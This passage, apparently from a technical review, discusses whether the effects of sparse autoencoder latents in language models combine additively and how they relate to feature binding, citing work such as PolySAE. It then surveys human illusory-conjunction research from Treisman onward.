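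Changing the SAE's design can reduce the problem. In Cao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 Small, Matryoshka SAEs learned far fewer combinations than Top-K SAEs. Their own Tree SAE, which arranges latents in a tree and lets each one fire only when its parent is active, did nearly as well. If "yellow shovel" were a child of "shovel", the "shovel" latent would have to be active whenever "yellow shovel" was. A low loss rate for such pairs would be weaker evidence about the language model, because the SAE's design would force the noun to keep its latent.

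### Taking composed latents apart

A latent for a combination can still contain information about its parts, because its direction may be a mixture of the parts' directions. Leask and colleagues looked for these parts by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE describes each direction as a sum of about four meta-latents from a dictionary of 2,304. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

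These descriptions help identify the latent. When Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that some latents in large SAEs combine latents that smaller SAEs learn. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and this kind of breakdown doesn't show that the language model itself assembles "Einstein" from these parts.

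Meta-latents are useful in the adjective experiment because signatures ignore similarities between latents. Suppose an SAE replaces its "shovel" latent with a "yellow shovel" latent whose direction is halfway between those for "yellow" and "shovel". The lost-latent rate for the "shovel" latent is 100%, even though the new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the old one. Comparing meta-latents, or the directions themselves, could show that the new latent still represents "shovel".

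### Do such specific latents support holism?

Philosophers disagree about whether the meanings of words are made up of more basic meanings. On a decompositional view, the meaning of "king" might consist of *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. On a holist view, expressions get their meanings at least partly from their relations to other expressions. Language models seem to fit holism because they place words with similar meanings close together, but SAE latents look like candidates for the basic meanings on the decompositional view.

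Grindrod (2026) argues in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that the latents are not suitable parts. Latents are not units of meaning just because an activation can be rebuilt from them. If we printed every English word on a sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, we could reuse some strips in different words, but we could not learn anything about what the words mean from the strips. The latents would also have to look like basic meanings, and most do not. A random sample from Gemma 2 2B included latents for air conditioning systems, video compression standards and pilot credentials. On the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, a small SAE had four main active latents. The one that contributed the most detected forms of "grow", and another detected words ending in "-ing".

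Grindrod concludes that latents are compatible with holism, as additional items in the network of related meanings. This is weaker than saying that latents support holism, and Grindrod notes that a flat list of latents looks more like atomism, the view that each unit has its meaning independently of the others. The defence of holism also requires a countable number of features, although directions in a continuous space are not countable. Grindrod replies that we should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning.

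The argument counts against treating SAE latents as basic meanings, but it does not show that the model lacks such meanings. Absorption and the preference for combinations would make latents overly specific even if the model used simple features, so specific latents are poor evidence for either view. The lost-latent result is also inconclusive, because decomposition does not require a noun to keep all its parts in every phrase. In Grindrod's example, "toy lion", a model might remove *ferocious* and *dangerous* from "lion" and add *cuddly*.

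### When a noun should lose latents

The toy lion raises a problem for the union hypothesis, because some adjectives change what we can say about the noun. Formal semantics, which describes meanings with tools such as set theory, distinguishes several kinds of adjectives. The simplest are intersective adjectives, such as "red" in "red balls". The red balls are the things that are in both the set of red things and the set of balls. They have the union of the two sets' properties, so intersective adjectives fit the hypothesis.

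"Skilful" works differently, because a skilful surgeon who also plays the violin need not be a skilful violinist. There is therefore no single set of skilful things to intersect with the surgeons. Linguists call such adjectives subsective, because the skilful surgeons are a subset of the surgeons. "Fake" is usually privative, meaning that a fake gun is not a gun. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) notes that such adjectives are a challenge for theories that build the meaning of a phrase from its parts, and linguists have proposed several competing accounts of them.

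| Phrase | What follows | What the signature should do |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball | It is red and it is a ball | Keep "ball" and add "red" |
| Skilful surgeon | She is a surgeon, and skilful at surgery | Keep "surgeon" and add a skill that depends on the noun |
| Fake gun | It looks like a gun but is not one | Keep the appearance and drop the function |

The classes are not perfectly clear-cut. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) calls adjectives only "typically" privative or subsective, and one of its examples is an amputee's "fake leg", which performs many of a leg's functions.

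This objection does not explain the losses that Bolik and colleagues found, because most of their adjectives leave the noun true of the object. Size adjectives are not strictly intersective, since a small elephant is a large animal, but a small elephant is still an elephant. However, only the object's membership in the noun's category has to survive, and the noun's other associations can weaken. A green banana is still a banana, but adding "green" should weaken the associations of "banana" with yellow and sweetness.

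The latents active on a noun can also include some that have little to do with its meaning. In "This is a shovel", one latent might detect a noun directly after "a". Adding "yellow" before the noun should turn that latent off, and a second adjective would have no further effect on it. This could help explain why the first adjective usually had the largest effect.

### A fairer test

A better test would count only the latents that distinguish "shovel" from other nouns across many sentences. It would measure how much each latent changes instead of whether it crosses a threshold. Weak activations can be misleading. For example, Cao and colleagues found a latent for time words that also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat". The test would also compare the latents' directions, so that replacing a "shovel" latent with a "yellow shovel" latent does not count as a total loss.

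Signature overlap is a doubtful measure of meaning even for single words. Bolik and colleagues grouped words such as "hawk" and "penguin" by similarity and compared the groups with human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer scored 0.43 using the original activations and 0.30 using SAE signatures. In Gemma 3 4B, signatures scored slightly higher than activations, 0.47 against 0.44. Neither method reliably reflected which members of a category people consider more typical, such as robins over penguins among birds.

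Including all three kinds of adjective would show whether the loss of a noun's latents depends on meaning. If it does, "fake" should remove more of the latents specific to "gun" than "black" does, and people's judgements of whether a fake gun is a gun could help predict how many latents are lost. If "fake" and "black" remove equal numbers, the loss rate probably reflects the change in wording more than the change in meaning.

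The test also needs a baseline in which the adjective comes before the noun but doesn't describe it, such as "The wall is yellow. This is a shovel." Bolik and colleagues compared each phrase only with the bare noun or with the phrase one adjective shorter. If "shovel" loses as many latents in the baseline as in "This is a yellow shovel", the losses have little to do with combining the two words. If the same "yellow" latents appear at "shovel" in both texts, they show only that the text mentioned yellow, not what was yellow.

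## Whether the effects of sparse latents add up

A list of active latents doesn't show how those latents affect the model's output. Because the later layers are nonlinear, the latents' joint effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

### Removing latents in combination

Ma, Mei and Sala measured this in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the activation at one token and one layer and found its 16 most active latents. Each latent contributes its strength times its direction, zᵢdᵢ. They then repeated the following steps many times:

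1. Pick a random subset of the 16 latents to keep, with each latent equally likely to stay or go.
2. Subtract the contributions of the other latents from the activation.
3. Leave the rest of the activation alone, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Keeping all 16 latents therefore gives the original activation.
4. Run the remaining layers and record one number, usually the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one.

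There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible subsets. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 for each prompt, fitted a formula to 256 of them and tested it on the other 128. The simplest formula gives every latent a fixed effect θᵢ and adds up the effects of the latents in the kept subset S:

output(S) ≈ θ₀ + Σ_{i in S} θᵢ

### The SAE Additivity Residual

The SAE Additivity Residual is the share of the output's variance that the best formula of this kind leaves unexplained:

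residual = mean squared error of the best sum / variance of the output over subsets

It is 0 if the effects add up exactly, and 1 if the sum predicts no better than the average output.

In an example with two latents, the output is 0 with neither, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects miss, here 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. The four outputs have a mean of 1.25 and a variance of 1.1875. The best additive fit starts at −0.25 and adds 1.5 for each latent, so it predicts −0.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 2.75. Each prediction is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 0.0625. Dividing this by the variance gives a residual of 0.0625/1.1875, or about 0.053.

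The sum explains about 95% of the variance, even though the two latents' joint effect is one and a half times the total of their separate effects. Extra latents can make the interaction even harder to detect. If 14 more latents each add 1 to the output without interacting with anything, the unexplained share of the variance falls to 1.3%. Even when the output is 1 if both latents are active and 0 otherwise, a sum explains two thirds of the variance.

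The fitted effects also differ from those a researcher would find by testing latents one at a time. In the example, either latent alone raises the output by 1, which predicts an increase of 2 for the pair, but the actual increase is 3. With these single-latent effects, the unexplained share is 0.21, four times the residual. The residual is a best case for additive prediction because the effects were fitted to data that included many combinations.

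### Small residuals in three models

Ma and colleagues tested Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six tasks: copying a repeated name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun in a biography, recalling a fact, making a greater-than comparison and identifying an indirect object. In the last task, known as IOI, the model reads that Mary and John went to the store and John gave a drink to someone, and it should answer "Mary".

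At the late layers used for the main comparison, the median residual ranged from 0.015 for IOI in Mistral to 0.082 for pronouns in Llama, so a sum explained between 92% and 98% of the variance for a typical prompt.

That could be because the SAE's latents are good units, or because the rest of the model responds almost linearly to any small change. To separate these explanations, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them. The mixtures lie in the same subspace and add up to the same total, and the modified activations have the same average and spread, so the comparison isolates the choice of units. Here are the medians for four of the 18 settings, from 100 prompts each.

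| Model and task | SAE latents | Random mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 |
| Llama, greater-than | 0.0630 | 0.1776 |
| Gemma, IOI | 0.0213 | 0.0240 |
| Mistral, greater-than | 0.0646 | 0.0656 |

The SAE latents had the lower median in all 18 settings, though the last row was almost a tie. The largest median for the mixtures, shown in the right-hand column, was 0.1776, so a sum still explained at least 82% of the variance when the units were arbitrary. SAE latents predict effects better than random units do, but most of the additivity does not depend on them.

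The residual also tended to be smaller at later layers, where fewer nonlinear steps remain. In Mistral, the residual for recalling facts fell from 0.27 at layer 8 to 0.055 at layer 24. Between early and late layers, the residual fell in eight of nine comparisons; the exception was name copying in Llama, where it rose from 0.20 to 0.26. The residual for the random mixtures also fell in eight of nine. Removing only half of each contribution lowered the residual in eight of the nine settings tested. A small residual therefore applies only to the layer, set of latents and size of intervention tested.

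Reconstruction quality is no substitute for this measurement. When Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, the sum was more likely to predict changes in the output in the wrong direction on prompts with larger residuals (correlations of 0.27 to 0.43). Reconstruction error was not positively correlated with these mistakes.

### What pairs of latents add

Ma and colleagues then gave each of the 120 pairs of latents its own term, which applies when both are present. They judged the result by rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the held-out subsets. The pair terms raised mean rank fidelity from 0.9782 to 0.9959 and improved it in all 18 settings. A formula with 120 random three-way terms in place of the pairs did worse in every setting, so the gain does not come just from having more coefficients.

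The plain sum already put the subsets nearly in the right order, which left little room for improvement. Pairs recovered 83% of what the sum had missed for facts in Mistral, but only 28% for greater-than comparisons in Gemma.

Other components of a model can interact more strongly on the same task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads in GPT-2 Small that help produce the right name in IOI. Removing the three main heads changed the model's preference for that name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all 11 did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so testing the heads one at a time would badly underestimate their combined effect. The contrast with the SAE results is smaller than it looks, because two equally important components with a ratio of 1.9 would leave a residual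 of only about 0.10.

Adding up the effects of individual features can also overestimate their combined effect. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found that removing three features together from a model of single-cell biology had less than the summed effect in 94.1% of the cases examined.

### A harder test with steering

People who use SAEs to control a model usually add directions to its activations, which is called steering. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer. They measured the model's accuracy with 1,024 combinations of these directions on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark.

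The sum did much worse here, with a residual of 0.64 and a rank fidelity of 0.5874. Adding pair terms lowered the residual to 0.39, which still leaves over a third of the variance unexplained, and raised rank fidelity to 0.7790. But in five of the 14 subjects, pair terms increased the error on new combinations, and in law the residual rose from 0.77 to 0.93. A likely reason is overfitting, because the pairwise formula has 137 coefficients and accuracy on 100 questions moves in steps of a whole percentage point.

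It is hard to say which change made the task harder. Steering adds directions instead of removing them, and adding a direction at layer 12 changes the activations to which the other 15 are later added. Accuracy also depends on a threshold, because an answer is counted as correct only when its logit is higher than all the others. Two directions might each raise the correct answer's logit too little to change the model's answer, but raise it enough together. Their effects on accuracy would then not add up, even though their effects on the logit could add up exactly.

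### An autoencoder that multiplies latents

The interactions so far arise after the activation, in the layers that process it. An SAE's decoder may also be wrong to treat the activation itself as a sum. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder but add products of two and three latents to the decoder:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σᵢⱼₖ zᵢzⱼzₖgᵢⱼₖ

The first two terms are an ordinary SAE. The vector bᵢⱼ is what the decoder adds when latents i and j are active together, and gᵢⱼₖ is the equivalent for three latents. Koromilas and colleagues give the example of "Starbucks", which activates one latent for "star" and another for "coffee" and "tea". An ordinary SAE can either use a separate latent for the company or add "star" to "coffee", which can't represent anything beyond the two parts. The product term lets the decoder add a separate direction for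 the pair.

The SAEs had 16,384 latents, which make about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate vector for each. PolySAE therefore builds them all from a few shared ones. Each latent i has a short list of numbers uᵢᵣ, and

bᵢⱼ = Σᵣ uᵢᵣuⱼᵣcᵣ

In GPT-2 Small, r ranges from 1 to 64, and the additions increase the SAE's parameter count by about 3%. Dooms, Wiggins and Gauderis (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, make the latents themselves quadratic, so that a latent responds to products of activation entries.

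Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE on four language models with three types of SAE. Reconstruction was about as good as with ordinary SAEs. When a single latent was used to classify texts by topic, sentiment, language and similar categories, the average F1 score was about 8 points higher. The improvement was smallest on the largest model, Gemma-2-2B, at between 0.7 and 4.7 points. These tests used only individual latents, so they show that training with product terms improves the latents, but they don't test the products themselves.

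Koromilas and colleagues tested whether the products capture meaning or just words that often appear together by comparing the strength of each pair's interaction with how often both latents were active. The correlation was 0.06. In an ordinary SAE, the covariance of two latents had a correlation of 0.82 with the same count. This baseline is weak, because covariance is large when two latents tend to be active together. The low correlation is evidence against the idea that the decoder simply memorises common pairs, but an interaction can be unrelated to frequency and still be meaningless.

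They therefore asked GPT-4o-mini to score 70,000 pairs on how well the concept each pair implied matched the sentences where both latents were active. It scored 8,550 pairs, or 12%, above 0.9 out of 1. Without scores for randomly chosen pairs, we can't tell how many would have scored that high by chance. The published examples vary in quality. "Canadian" with "oil" on the word "Pipeline", in a sentence about Keystone, is a sensible combination, but "alleged" with "level" on "leveled", in a sentence about accusations against generals, looks more like an accident of spelling.

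The steering test adds only the two directions, aᵢ + aⱼ, and leaves out bᵢⱼ, so it doesn't settle the question either. Adding PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" led GPT-2 Small to mention the Keystone XL pipeline, while adding an ordinary SAE's directions led it to mention the Trans Mountain pipeline. PolySAE's directions did better on 21 of 27 concepts. This is evidence that PolySAE learns more useful directions and that their sum can elicit the compound concept.

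The product terms also can't restore a lost pairing. Suppose the latents for red, blue, square and circle are all active at strength 1, as they would be for either of our two scenes. Every product, including red × square and red × circle, is then also 1 in both scenes, so the reconstruction is the same. Smolensky's tensor products avoid this by multiplying the features of each object *before* adding the objects together. PolySAE multiplies after the addition, when the information about which features belong to which object is already lost.

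### Why additive effects do not establish binding

Ma and colleagues' experiment never changes what belongs to what, so its results are only weak evidence that a transformer's latents combine like independent words. It removes parts of a single prompt's activation and measures how much each part contributes to the answer. Binding hardly matters for several of the tasks. For example, a model can solve IOI by choosing the name that occurs only once, without representing who gave the drink to whom.

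This test could miss binding even in a task that requires it. With the prompt "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London. Where does Alice live?", the activation at the end of the prompt may already contain the answer by a late layer. Removing several latents that each support "Paris" could then lower its logit by about the sum of their separate effects. The residual would be close to zero because the model had matched Alice to Paris in an earlier step, which the experiment did not touch.

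The effects of binding can be about as far from additive as possible. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the markers that tie names to cities, swapping only the names' markers or only the cities' markers ruined the answers, and swapping both restored them. The residual computed from the four accuracies for the first person is above 0.999. Each swap has almost no effect on average, because it lowers accuracy when made alone and raises it by about as much when made after the other. Accuracy depends only on whether the two sets of markers match, which a sum of separate effects cannot represent.

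A large residual would not establish binding, though. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small interact because they do the same job, and a threshold on accuracy can produce an interaction between any two directions.

Because Ma and colleagues estimated the effects separately for each prompt, a latent's effect can also differ between prompts. A latent could raise the output by 2 in one prompt and lower it by 2 in another, with a residual of zero in both. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for this variation in Gemma-2-2B by removing the same latent in many contexts and comparing the resulting changes across the model's logits. Few latents pushed the logits in a consistent direction across contexts.

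The effects were most scattered for latents active when the model has to use a pairing from the prompt. In one such task, the model reads that every "storpist" is a "stopin" and must later complete the same rule. A latent that helps with this lookup should favour "stopin" in one prompt and a different invented word in the next, so we would expect its effects to be scattered. Latents for facts such as a city's country had more orderly effects, though usually along several directions. Some of the difference may come from how Hoang and colleagues selected the latents. They chose the city latents by testing which ones changed the answer when swapped between prompts, and the others by their activity on correct answers.

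A test of binding would have to change the pairing. A researcher could look for latents that carry the markers and repeat Feng and Steinhardt's exchanges on those latents alone. If the latents carry the binding, the answers should change as they did in the original experiments.

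## Human observers who see the right features on the wrong objects

People also misbind features, and psychologists can induce this by briefly showing them a display while they do another task. The standard demonstration comes from Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt's 1982 paper *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*. In one experiment, three letters in different colours appeared in a row with a black digit at each end. People reported the two digits first, then any coloured letters they had seen. If the letters were a pink T, a green N and a brown X, a person might report a green T.

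In *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, Treisman reports showing people a display of letters and digits for about 200 milliseconds. The digits were meant to divide people's attention so that they could not attend to each letter in turn. People reported illusory conjunctions on about one-third of trials, nearly as often as they reported correct combinations. Similarity between the objects made no difference in these experiments. People filled a large triangle with the blue of a small outline circle as readily as with the blue of another large triangle.

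The one-third figure can include misperceived colours as well as misbindings. Treisman and Schmidt addressed this in a search experiment, which *Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes in detail. People again reported two digits, then said whether the display had contained a particular target, such as a red N. Some displays without the target had both of its features on different letters, for example a green N, a red X and a blue S. Others had only one of its features, for example a green N, a brown X and a blue S. People wrongly reported the target in 35% of the first kind and 22% of the second. Misreading green as red could cause errors in both, but only the first kind has a red to misplace, so the 13-point difference estimates the rate of misbinding. The task was hard, and people detected the target in only 68% of the displays that contained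 it.

A third experiment used four shapes that differed in colour, size, outline and whether they were filled. A cue after the display showed people which shape to describe. Henderson and McClelland (2020) recount in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention* that people gave that shape the features of its neighbours more often than features that were nowhere in the display. This difference disappeared when Treisman and Schmidt dropped the digits, but they also made the task easier by telling people in advance where the target would be. Navon and Ehrlich (1995) point out in *Illusory conjunctions* that the exposure time and the delay before the report had changed as well.

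### Feature integration theory

*A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) had already predicted such errors. In this theory, the visual system first registers simple features such as "red" and "vertical" everywhere at once, processing colour and orientation separately. This stage can detect red somewhere in view, but to find out what is red, a person has to attend to a location. The features at that location then join into one object. Features outside attention are "free floating", so they can join in the wrong combinations.

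An unattended scene is therefore close to a list of features, which leaves the pairings ambiguous. Treisman found a similar ambiguity in textures. People easily see a border between patches that differ in colour or shape, but they struggle when one side has green circles and red triangles and the other has red circles and green triangles. The theory allows expectations to help, and Treisman and Gelade thought people were unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky even when attending to something else.

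Their main evidence came from visual search. Six people looked for a target among brown Ts and green Xs, in displays of 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters. In one condition, the target was anything blue or any S, so a single feature identified it. In the other, the target was a green T, which shares its colour with the Xs and its shape with the Ts. The table shows how many milliseconds each extra letter added to the search.

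| Target | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| A blue letter or an S | 3.1 | 25.1 |
| A green T | 28.7 | 67.1 |

Going from one letter to 30 added about 90 milliseconds to finding the single feature and about 830 to finding the green T. If people check letters one at a time and stop at the target, they check about half of them when it is there and all of them when it is not. Each extra letter should then add half as much time when the target is present as when it is absent, and for the green T the ratio was 0.43. With only one letter on the card, the green T was no harder to find than the other targets. Two people went on to complete 1,664 trials with the green T and still showed no sign of switching to a parallel search.

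Treisman and Gelade also considered whether the green T was hard to find just because it resembled every other letter in some way. They had people search for a medium-sized ellipse among smaller and larger ones, a task with the same pattern of resemblance but only one relevant feature, size. The searches were slow, some taking three seconds, but as displays grew, search time levelled off instead of rising in a straight line.

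Under the theory, people can also detect a feature without knowing where it is. In a related experiment, people had to say which of two targets, an orange letter or an H, appeared among pink Os and blue Xs, and where it was. When they placed it more than one square from its true position, they still named the right target about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Later work has weakened the case from search slopes. *Categorical grouping is not required for guided conjunction search* reports a search for a combination of colour and orientation that took only 6–7 milliseconds per item when the target was present. Searching for the orientation alone took 21 milliseconds per item. Treisman also acknowledged fast conjunction searches, and suggested that people can sometimes ignore a whole class of items without binding anything. For example, if the target is green and moves up and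 down, a person who ignores everything moving sideways only has to look for green. A steep slope therefore doesn't prove that a search requires binding, which also matters for the versions of these tasks that researchers now give to vision language models.

### Separating misbinding from guessing

A person who did not see a letter's colour may guess, and some guesses will match another letter's colour by chance. Experimenters estimate how often this happens from reports of colours that were not in the display.

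Here is an invented example. People choose from six colours, and three of them are in the display. For any one letter, two wrong colours were shown and three were absent. Suppose people report absent colours on 6% of trials, which is 2% for each. If guesses are spread evenly, guessing should also produce each of the two wrong shown colours 2% of the time, or 4% together. If people actually report them on 20% of trials, that leaves 16 percentage points for misbinding. In general, the estimate is

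misbinding = W − (w/a)·A

where W is the rate of wrong colours from the display, A is the rate of absent colours, and w and a are the numbers of colours of each kind.

Henderson and McClelland used this correction in a simpler task, with two digits and two letters in different colours. People reported the colour and identity of one letter, and there were four possible colours. For that letter, one wrong colour was shown and two were absent, so w/a is 1/2. The table applies the formula to their average error rates.

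| Task | Other letter's colour | Absent colours | Estimated misbinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report digits, then letter | 7.9% | 5.9% | 5.0 points |
| Ignore digits, report letter | 4.2% | 10.6% | −1.1 points |
| Order cued afterwards, digits first | 9.4% | 3.9% | 7.5 points |
| Order cued afterwards, letter first | 5.4% | 2.9% | 4.0 points |

In the second row, the researchers made the letters fainter and showed them for less time to keep accuracy about the same as in the first (80% against 79%). When people made mistakes, they reported colours that were not there instead of the other letter's colour. A second task thus affects what kind of mistake people make, even when the number of mistakes stays about the same.

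The last two rows are from a test of whether people see the letters correctly but forget the pairing while they report the digits. A cue told them whether to report the letters or the digits first. It appeared only after the display had gone, so they could not prepare differently. Reporting the letters first reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Memory seems to explain some of the effect and perception the rest.

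The negative estimate in the second row shows that guesses are not always spread evenly. Henderson and McClelland suggest that people sometimes noticed the other letter's colour and ruled it out, since the two letters were never the same colour. If so, the correction underestimates misbinding.

The formula can also overestimate how often people have an illusion. Someone who knows that the display contained pink, green and brown, but not which letter had which colour, might choose among the three at random. They would name a wrong colour from the display two-thirds of the time and never an absent one, so the formula would give 67 points for misbinding. This person doesn't know how the colours and letters were paired, but may never have seen a green T.

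### What people see when they misbind

In *Perceived Quality and Number of Illusorily Combined Visual Features*, Hann (1994) tested whether illusory objects look like real ones. People searched for a plus sign in displays that sometimes contained only horizontal and vertical lines. They were less confident in an illusory plus than in a real one, which could mean that some reports were guesses or that illusory objects look less distinct.

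Hann also asked people to count the items. If a loose horizontal line and a loose vertical line merge into a plus, the display should seem to have one item fewer, but the count did not fall. In Prinzmetal's earlier experiments with plus signs, five of the 12 participants remarked unprompted that they sometimes saw more pluses or lines than he had told them to expect. These results would make sense if the visual system can copy a feature to a second object without removing it from the first. Such an error is a misbinding but not an attribute swap, because the objects do not exchange anything.

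The features also do not combine at random. Prinzmetal drew his lines inside circles arranged in two groups, and held constant the distance between the lines and their distance from the centre of gaze. People reported an illusory plus on 22% of trials when the horizontal and vertical lines were in the same group and on 15% when they were in different groups. With two lines of the same orientation, which cannot make a plus, the rates were 7% and 5%. *The structure of illusory conjunctions reveals hierarchical binding of multipart objects* likewise argues that features outside precise attention stay in clusters that belong to larger objects. A plain list of features is too simple a description of what people represent before they attend to something, even if it explains why errors are possible.

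### Patients who misbind at long exposures

Healthy observers usually mix up the features of objects that are far apart only when they are hurried or distracted. Some people with Bálint's syndrome, which follows damage to both parietal lobes (towards the top and back of the brain), do so even when they have plenty of time to look. They typically see only one object at a time. One patient, R.M., looked at two coloured letters, such as a blue O and a red T, for as long as ten seconds. He still reported a wrong combination, such as a red O, on 23% of trials. That figure is not corrected for guessing, but ten seconds is long enough to see the letters.

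R.M. was also very poor at judging where things were, as feature integration theory would predict if a shared location joins the features. In *Feature binding, attention and object perception*, Treisman (1998) takes such deficits as evidence that the parietal lobes have a role in binding. The Association for Psychological Science's *Mind in a Bind* describes a patient in this research who could not detect that a display contained two colours until lines joined the elements in pairs of different colours. The patient then saw both colours, apparently because each pair had become a single object.

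The patients show that a person can identify letters and colours but fail to match them, even without time pressure. Damage this extensive impairs more than one ability, however, so these cases cannot establish that binding is a separate process with its own location in the brain.

### Misbinding away from the centre of gaze

Healthy people can also misbind features even with unlimited attention if the objects are close together and off to one side. Henderson and McClelland cite an experiment in which Prinzmetal and colleagues showed people a tight row of letters in the upper right of the display. People gave one letter its neighbour's colour whether the row appeared for 150 milliseconds or much longer, and whether or not they had a second task.

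These errors look like crowding, in which nearby objects interfere with one another in peripheral vision. Crowding usually happens when the gap between two objects is less than about half their distance from the point where the person is looking. If an object is 4 degrees from that point, anything within about 2 degrees of it would then crowd it. Henderson and McClelland argue that most published illusory conjunctions are crowding errors and reflect the coarseness of peripheral vision more than attention.

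A smaller group of experiments, including those of Treisman and Schmidt, found misbinding between objects too far apart to crowd each other, and only these could support feature integration theory. Work by Cohen and Ivry suggested that two letters exchanged features only when both lay between the two digits, as though attention covered that region and only features inside it could mix.

Henderson and McClelland repeated the experiment with 18 people and found that only the position of the letter to be reported mattered. When the digits were near the centre, accuracy was 8.6 points lower if that letter was just inside a digit than if it was just outside. The position of the other letter, which supplied the wrong colour, made no reliable difference. They propose that attending to a digit casts a "shadow" towards the centre of gaze, where letters are poorly processed and observers fill in colour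 from elsewhere. This explanation keeps a role for attention but drops the claim that features mix only within the attended region.

*The eye that binds* found that eye movements did not disrupt feature integration, even though they shift each object to a different part of the retina several times a second, and a system that binds features by location would have to keep track of the change. Its tests included whether people would report an R after seeing a P and a Q, and whether they would mix up the colours of two letters. With or without an eye movement, most participants misbound features more often than other errors would predict, though individuals differed greatly. Misbinding was also more common for the letter on the left, which people usually reported first and more confidently. Guessing should have produced the opposite pattern, so this is some evidence that the errors were real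 misperceptions.

### Swap errors in working memory

The same error occurs when people recall a display after it has gone. *Ignoring versus updating in working memory reveal differential roles of attention* calls it a misbinding or swap error, in which a person asked for the orientation of one remembered item reports that of another. In the older tasks that Schneegans and Bays describe, people compare two displays, which may contain the same features paired differently. Asking people to reproduce a feature exactly is more informative, because the answer shows which item the feature came from.

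Bays, Catalao and Husain (2009) separated the possible sources of an answer with a mixture model. People saw several coloured squares, and later chose the colour of one of them on a continuous colour wheel. If t is the correct colour and o₁, …, oₘ are the colours of the other items, the probability of answering r is

p(r) = α·N(r − t) + β·(1/m)·Σᵢ N(r − oᵢ) + γ/360

N is a bell curve wrapped around the wheel, and α, β and γ add up to 1. The first term describes imprecise memory of the right item, the second describes swaps, and the third describes random guesses spread over all 360 degrees. Fitting the model to many answers estimates β, the rate of swaps.

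The earlier correction also works on a continuous scale. In another invented example, 12% of answers are random. A 30-degree window around another item's colour covers a twelfth of the colour wheel, so it should catch 1% of all answers by chance. If the correct colour is far from the window and 6% of all answers fall inside it, about 5% can be attributed to swaps.

Critics have since objected that some of these swaps may be deliberate guesses. Someone who has forgotten the requested colour but remembers another may offer that one instead of choosing at random. The model counts this as a swap, although the person never believed that the colour belonged to the item. The experimenter also has to indicate which item to recall, usually by its position, and a person who misjudges the position can report a neighbour's colour even though every colour in memory is attached to the right place. Finally,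 the model gives every memory the same precision. If some memories are much vaguer than others, the bell curve will fit badly, and the model may classify the stray answers as guesses or swaps.

### Rosenholtz's rival account

Ruth Rosenholtz explains the same errors without assuming that attention joins features. In *Demystifying visual awareness*, she argues that the eye and brain lose some of the information about which features go together when they encode the image in peripheral vision. Her broader theory is that peripheral vision summarises patches of the image, with larger patches further from the centre of gaze. If a red square and a blue circle share a patch, the summary may record the colours and shapes more reliably than their arrangement, and attending to the patch cannot recover what the summary leaves out.

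That cannot fully explain the errors with Treisman and Schmidt's letters, which were at the centre of gaze, where vision is sharpest. Rosenholtz attributes these errors to the complexity of the decision, because identifying two outer digits and three middle letters, with their colours and positions, is too much to do at once. On this account, people still lack a resource, but the shortage would affect any decision of similar complexity, whether or not it involved binding.

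She also warns against reading too much into the mistakes people made. The experimenters adjusted the exposure time so that people would make some errors but not just guess. At that level of difficulty, the obvious errors are to put an item in the wrong place or to give it another item's colour.

Henderson and McClelland's results count against one version of this argument. When people ignored the digits and the letters were fainter, they were about as accurate as before, but the misbinding disappeared, so moderate difficulty is not enough to produce it. Rosenholtz could answer that faint letters make the evidence worse but leave the decision simple, so this comparison does not rule out her account. The effect of the letter's position is harder for her to explain, because people had the same things to report wherever the letter appeared. Decision complexity could explain that effect only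 in combination with peripheral encoding. Crowding is the obvious candidate, but it should also have occurred when people ignored the digits.

Adding digits makes the decision more complex and also divides attention between locations. To separate the theories, an experiment would have to do one without the other.

### Whether there is a problem to solve

Vincent Di Lollo's *The feature-binding problem is an ill-posed problem* (2012) argues that the binding problem arises only if the brain first separates colour, shape and motion and then has to reunite them. Di Lollo rejects this account in favour of one based on repeated exchanges between higher and lower visual areas, in which the features are never separated and so don't need to be bound.

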